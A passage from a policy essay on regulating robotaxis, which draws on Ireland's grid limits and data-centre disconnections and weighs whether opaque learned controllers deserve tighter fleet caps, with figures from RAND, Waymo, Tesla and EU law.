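Under this definition, though, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or a human has to drive it, on site or remotely. Read literally, this excludes a car that waits an hour for a remote worker's confirmation and then drives on by itself, so most of the stalls in San Francisco might have gone unreported under this heading. A better rule would cover any stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than a few minutes for reasons other than traffic.

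### Ireland's limit on converter-connected power

The island of Ireland has long capped the share of its electricity that can come from sources connected to the grid through electronic converters, such as wind farms, solar panels, batteries and undersea cables. The programs that control these converters are mostly not learned, but the cap is still a useful precedent because it concerns how large numbers of similar devices behave together. No city has yet set a similar cap on robotaxis' share of its traffic.

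Conventional power stations have heavy generators that spin in step with the grid. If a large power station or customer suddenly disconnects, the energy stored in their rotation, called inertia, slows the change in the grid's frequency and gives operators time to respond. Converters usually don't provide this. EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025-2035* (2025), from the grid operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland, defines the share as

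$$\frac{\text{non-synchronous generation} + \text{net imports}}{\text{demand} + \text{net exports}}$$

"Non-synchronous" sources do not spin in step with the grid. If demand is 4,500 MW and exports are 500 MW, a limit of 75% of the total allows 3,750 MW from non-synchronous sources. If 4,200 MW is available from them, operators have to turn down 450 MW.

The limit was based on studies in 2010 and 2011, and the operators meant it to be temporary. They raise it through trials. Specialists first simulate a higher share under many conditions, and a committee decides whether to allow a trial with strict criteria, including how many hours the grid must run at the new level. Control-room staff can suspend the trial at any time. The committee later ends the trial, extends it to gather more evidence, or makes the new limit permanent.

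One such trial raised the limit from 65% to 70% and then 75% (EirGrid, 2023). EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2023-2030* (2022) lists a 75% limit for 2022. The operators planned to try 80% in 2025 and hoped to remove the limit in 2027 if more local limits could replace it. But their *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026), dated 28 August, still lists 75%.

A cautious share limit leaves some available wind energy unused. EirGrid (2026) reports that operators turned away 13.2% of Ireland's available wind energy in the first half of 2026. The share limit accounts for only part of that figure, which also includes energy turned away because of local bottlenecks and surplus power.

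The Irish limit applies to the share at each moment, not to the number of wind farms, so companies may build more than the grid can always use. A city could similarly limit how many robotaxis are on the road at once, with a lower limit during a storm. The trial process would also suit a city, because officials could raise the limit in steps and reverse a step immediately. But a trial without disturbances would reveal little about shared failures, so the city would have to create some, such as a planned loss of connection.

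Grid operators also have a physical measure of danger that cities lack. They keep the frequency from changing faster than 1 hertz (Hz) per second. If customers using $P$ megawatts suddenly disconnect from a 50 Hz grid whose inertia is $H$ megawatt-seconds, the frequency initially changes at a rate of

$$\frac{50\,P}{2H}$$

The August update sets a minimum inertia of 28,000 megawatt-seconds and limits the demand and exports that one fault could disconnect to 900 MW. With that inertia, a 900 MW loss would change the grid's frequency by 0.8 Hz per second, safely below the limit, while a 1,150 MW loss would change it by 1.03 Hz per second. For a city, the closest equivalent may be how many stalled cars crews can clear in an hour.

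### Data centres that disconnect together

Ireland's grid also has a problem with common-cause failure among customers. When a fault briefly lowers the voltage, most data centres switch to their own backup power to protect their computers. EirGrid and SONI's *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025) explains that even sites far from the fault do this. Each site is acting sensibly, but together they remove a large part of the country's demand within moments. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) lists five cases:

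| Date | Demand lost | Share of all data-centre demand |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | 74 MW | 16% |
| 13 December 2022 | 204 MW | 34% |
| 26 January 2025 | 321 MW | 44% |
| 8 May 2025 | 387 MW | 52% |
| 6 June 2026 | 480 MW | 52% |

The loss grew more than sixfold in under five years. These faults were all relatively mild, and EirGrid estimates that a worse one could disconnect 90% of data-centre demand. That demand peaked at about 1,000 MW in June 2026, so the loss would be about 900 MW, which is the limit. The Irish energy regulator, CRU, warns that a fault could cause power cuts that the grid operator can't control.

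The data centres are on separate sites, but they respond alike because their protective settings are similar. Robotaxis from different companies could also respond alike if each company programs its cars to stop when they lose their connection, so competition between the companies may not provide diversity.

For now, the operators limit exports and keep more inertia on the grid, which raises costs and can waste renewable power. EirGrid and SONI's *Shaping Our Electricity Future Advisory Council Meeting #14* (2026) reports that the problem is also delaying key operational projects, which may be why the share limit hasn't risen.

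EirGrid's simulations suggest that extra inertia and reserves can't solve the problem alone. EirGrid has an interest in that conclusion, since it wants data centres to share the burden, but the growth in the table supports it. EirGrid has proposed that data centres stay connected through brief faults. Those that can't do so yet would get up to 24 months to comply, and their demand would be capped in the meantime.

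A robotaxi permit could work the same way. A company would have a low cap on the number of cars it could run until it showed, with many cars at once, that they can get out of traffic after losing their connection, maps or remote staff. The cap would then rise for the cars that passed, and the company would have to repeat the test if it changed the software or staffing behind that result.

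## Should opacity by itself mean a tighter limit?

Regulators who limit fleet size, operating area and speed rarely ask whether anyone can inspect the controller's logic. Some people think they should, and would give two cars with the same crash record different permits if only one had logic that could be inspected. Others would consider only the record. A position between these two is the most defensible, because opacity doesn't make a car more dangerous but does remove evidence that a company needs when it changes its software or moves to new streets.

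### What a reviewer could learn from readable logic

A clean record shows that a controller worked, but not why. Suppose one network slows down for roadworks because it recognizes a closed lane, and another because it recognizes orange cones. In a city where road crews always put out cones, the two networks drive identically, however many miles they cover. In a city where crews use striped barriers instead, only the first one slows down. If a reviewer could read the second network's rule, they would see that it depended on cones and would know what to test before deploying it in the second city.

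Developers of opaque controllers acknowledge this danger. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes how Tesla's network turns roughly two billion pieces of input, mostly 30 seconds of video from eight cameras, into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the network can learn "all kinds of spurious correlations" from so much input. To counter this, Tesla collects more examples of rare events.

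Repairs raise the same problem. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the human driver took over. Engineers rebuilt the scene in a simulator and confirmed that a newer network kept its distance. The rebuilt scene was missing a stop sign, which Elluswamy dismisses as unimportant. He is probably right, but nobody can confirm from the weights that the stop sign played no part in the original mistake. The test shows that the new network passes this scene, but not how far the repair extends to others.

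The third argument for tighter limits is that thousands of copies share any rare fault in a network, and a reviewer who can't read the network can't rule out such a fault by inspection.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of the explanations to distrust.

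Rudin also argues that accuracy does not require opacity. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. A readable model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more, because the team could then find mistakes in the data.

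Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as a table of ages or speeds. She accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks designers can still build some in. Driving involves both kinds of problem. Following the vehicle ahead takes three measurements, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a company needs an opaque network for that. But nobody has written a readable rule that reliably recognizes a child behind a parked van in a camera image.

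Some evidence suggests that interpretability needn't reduce driving performance. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn built a model whose internal maps show which parts of an image contribute to a command. They report that it had lower infraction scores and completed more of its routes than the best entries on the CARLA Leaderboard, a simulated driving benchmark. Rudin would probably not be satisfied with such maps, because she objects that knowing which parts of an image a network uses doesn't explain how it uses them.

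### People are opaque too

An examiner who passes a learner driver can't inspect the learner's brain, and the licence usually covers snow, motorways and cities the learner has never seen. One argument is that if society accepts this, it should also accept an opaque controller that performs at least as well in tests.

Human drivers' brains are opaque too, but the comparison with learned controllers is imperfect because examiners already know a great deal about people in general. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in daylight will almost certainly recognize one carrying an umbrella, while a network might not. Human drivers also don't all change overnight, as a fleet can after a software update, and one driver's blind spot isn't copied into 4,000 cars. Even so, many places restrict new drivers at night or with young passengers until they gain experience. These limits exist because there is little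 evidence about the driver, and they are lifted even though the driver's brain is still opaque.

Readable code fails too. Readability didn't prevent Pony.ai's rounding error, though it should have made the cause of the crash much easier to find.

The best argument against tighter limits for opacity alone is that controllers should be judged by how many people get hurt. Waymo's cars rely on large neural networks and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If a regulator held them back in favour of a readable controller with twice as many crashes, more people would be injured.

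### The cost of waiting

If a tighter limit delays safer cars, the delay also costs lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated this cost in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

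| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than human drivers | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer by 2035. Over the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any scenario. At best it saved about as many, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves found implausible. In the short term, early introduction saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

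A little arithmetic shows where the benefit comes from. If $D$ people a year die on the roads, automated cars drive a share $s$ of the miles, and they are safer by a fraction $g$, they save about

$$D \times s \times g$$

lives a year. With the 37,000 American deaths of 2016, a 5% share and cars that are 10% safer, that is 185 lives. With an 80% share and cars that are 90% safer, it is about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes decades later, and early introduction helps mainly because it brings those years forward. Delaying the whole process by one year costs roughly one mature year, or about 26,600 lives. The 20-year delay in the table costs 520,000, which is close to the same rate.

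By comparison, a temporary fleet cap directly causes very few extra deaths. Holding a company to 1,000 cars instead of 5,000 for a year removes about 200 million automated miles, over which human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, the cap leads to about 0.2 extra deaths. The toll would reach thousands only if the cap also delayed all later deployment.

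Whether a cap slows learning depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that they improve by driving on the road. Elluswamy says Tesla's customers' cars can produce 500 years of driving data a day, or about 130 million miles at 30 mph, so capping Tesla's robotaxis would hardly reduce its supply of data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that nothing can substitute for miles without a human in the car, because those miles reveal situations that a supervising driver might smooth over. Each company is emphasizing the kind of data it has most of, but if Waymo is right, a strict cap slows learning as well as service.

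RAND says the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, but works out the consequences of assumptions a user chooses. The assumption that someone knows the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale matters especially for opaque controllers. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that proving a 20% reduction in deaths takes about 5 billion miles of driving, and halving the reduction roughly quadruples the distance. When asked how anyone would demonstrate the required safety, Kalra said nobody yet knew, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. The model also leaves out hacking, which could affect many cars at once.

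### Could a backlash reverse the result?

Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right policy probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the study.)

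In the table's scenarios, if a backlash ended automated driving for good and early introduction therefore saved nobody, waiting until 2040 would be better only if early introduction had at least a 47% chance of causing that backlash and waiting had none, which is a lot to assume. A short delay is much easier to justify. Waiting two years would lead to about 53,000 more deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent halt by about five percentage points.

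So far, backlashes have been smaller than that. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, Waymo kept operating and expanded. Good statistics don't guarantee trust, though. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published details of its software design after its cars were involved in the deaths of several pets. A serious fault in an opaque controller could damage trust more if the company couldn't explain what went wrong.

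### One network or several stages?

Engineers disagree about whether a car should run a single end-to-end network or a system with separate stages that they can check. Elluswamy argues that the boundaries between stages lose information. A car facing a large puddle may have to either drive through it or cross into the oncoming lane. A rule against driving through puddles then conflicts with a rule against entering that lane, and the right choice also depends on whether the car can see far enough ahead. Tesla's network learns such choices from the whole scene. Elluswamy adds that the company can attach probes to the network and study its written reasoning. However, experiments on other driving models suggest that written reasons can be a poor guide to what a network does.

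Waymo titled its main objection to purely end-to-end systems "You can't build trust with a black box". Its own vehicles use a few large models plus a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, purely end-to-end systems didn't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios gives no figures to support this and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

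Waymo's checking layer isn't fully readable either. The company says it is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning. A regulator could treat a fixed limit on braking or speed in that layer like any other simple monitor, but the learned part is a second opaque component and needs its own evidence.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate their differences. Waymo's driving model has three parts. One locates objects using cameras, lidar and radar, another interprets the scene as a whole, and a third chooses the car's path. The company trains all three together, end to end. Wayve promotes a single network, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system."

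Waymo's arrangement still gives a reviewer something extra to test. If a car hits a cyclist, engineers can check whether the first part had located her. If it hadn't, they know where to start the repair. Elluswamy has said that Tesla's older, modular software was much easier to debug. The advantage is limited because Waymo's system learns its own way of describing each object, so it is easier to check that the cyclist is on the list than to work out what the rest of her description means. Retraining end to end can also change all three parts at once, so engineers would have to test each one again.

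No comparison from 2025 or 2026 shows which design is safer. Elluswamy says Teslas crash less than half as often per mile with the self-driving software engaged as when driven manually, but in customers' cars a human supervises the software, so the figure reflects the software and the human together. Waymo's record covers cars with nobody at the wheel, but those cars also use lidar and detailed maps and drive different routes. A fair test would give both designs the same sensors, training data and streets. Until someone runs one, a regulator has no good reason to require either design.

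### Rules that single out learned components

At least one law treats a safety component more strictly because it uses machine learning. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment for six categories of machinery, according to a summary from the European Parliament. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The maker of a warehouse robot that stops for people may therefore need an outside assessor if the robot uses a learned detector, but may not if it uses a simple hand-written rule.

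It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025) says it does, but Intertek is a testing company and would gain from the broader reading. Either way, the trigger is machine learning, regardless of whether anyone can read the result. A short formula that a computer fitted to data could need an assessor, while hand-written code that is very hard to follow could go without one. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles or limit how many machines may operate.

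The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating opacity. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output and use it properly. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products such as road vehicles and aircraft, and the transparency duty isn't among them. Vehicle law is supposed to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The European Commission's *Article 109* provides for this by requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account for AI safety components when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.

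A future version of the EU's rules for automated vehicles could therefore add requirements for learned controllers. These would probably concern documentation, such as known limitations and expected accuracy, which a company could supply without translating the controller's weights into explicit rules. The July amendment moved machinery into the same group as vehicles but set a firmer timetable for it, requiring matching rules by 2 August 2028.

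### The same standard of evidence

A regulator could set no penalty for opacity but refuse to assume anything the company can't show. For a fleet that keeps the same software and streets, the formula based on clean miles would then set the cap regardless of how the controller works. An opaque controller would get the same cap as a readable one with the same record, and a higher cap than a readable one with a worse record.

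An update can require much more driving to verify if the controller is opaque than if it is readable. Suppose engineers can justify 99% confidence that an update to readable code made it no worse, but only 80% for a retrained network. By Zhao and colleagues' calculation, the readable code would need about 19 million further miles and the network about 170 million. Waymo would cover the shorter distance in about five weeks and the longer one in ten months. A company with 200 cars would need almost two years for the shorter distance and 17 years for the longer one. The same standard can therefore still be very hard for a small company with an opaque controller to meet.

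Readable logic shouldn't automatically earn a looser limit either, since reviewers miss things. A regulator could test reviewers by planting faults in a controller and counting how many they find. Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, and reviewers find none. If they would catch four out of five such faults, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would catch only one in five, it falls only to about 8%.

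The method of Bishop and colleagues converts this into a limit on fleet growth. Suppose the regulator always wants to be 95% confident that the next year will pass without a mishap. With a 10% chance of a fault, the fleet may double every six months. After the weak review, it may double about every five months. After the good review, the regulator is already more than 95% confident, so this calculation no longer limits growth.

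The maker of an opaque controller could earn the same credit through independent testing. A laboratory could keep a private set of test scenes and show that they expose four out of five deliberately defective networks. If the maker's network then passed, it would deserve the same 2%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but that weakness affects both kinds of review.

The wider permit depends on the evidence supporting the next step, and checkable stages, a simple monitor or private tests can all supply some, even if no readable controller can do the same job. If the standard did require a readable controller, supporters of end-to-end networks could call it a hidden penalty on opacity, because no such controller can yet drive through a city from camera images and so nobody would ever receive the wider permit.

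None of these tests rules out a rare fault shared by every copy, and people who want stricter treatment could object on that ground. The standard already accounts for such a fault. A city that bases its cap on how many stalled cars it can clear has to assume that a shared fault could stop every copy, unless the company shows otherwise. The maker of a readable controller also has to provide this evidence, though it is easier to produce when the logic can be inspected.

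People injured by a car may also want to know why it hit them, however rarely such cars crash. They can't learn this from an opaque network, but the car's recordings can show what its sensors detected and when it braked. A duty to keep those recordings and hand them over would help injured people more than a smaller fleet would.
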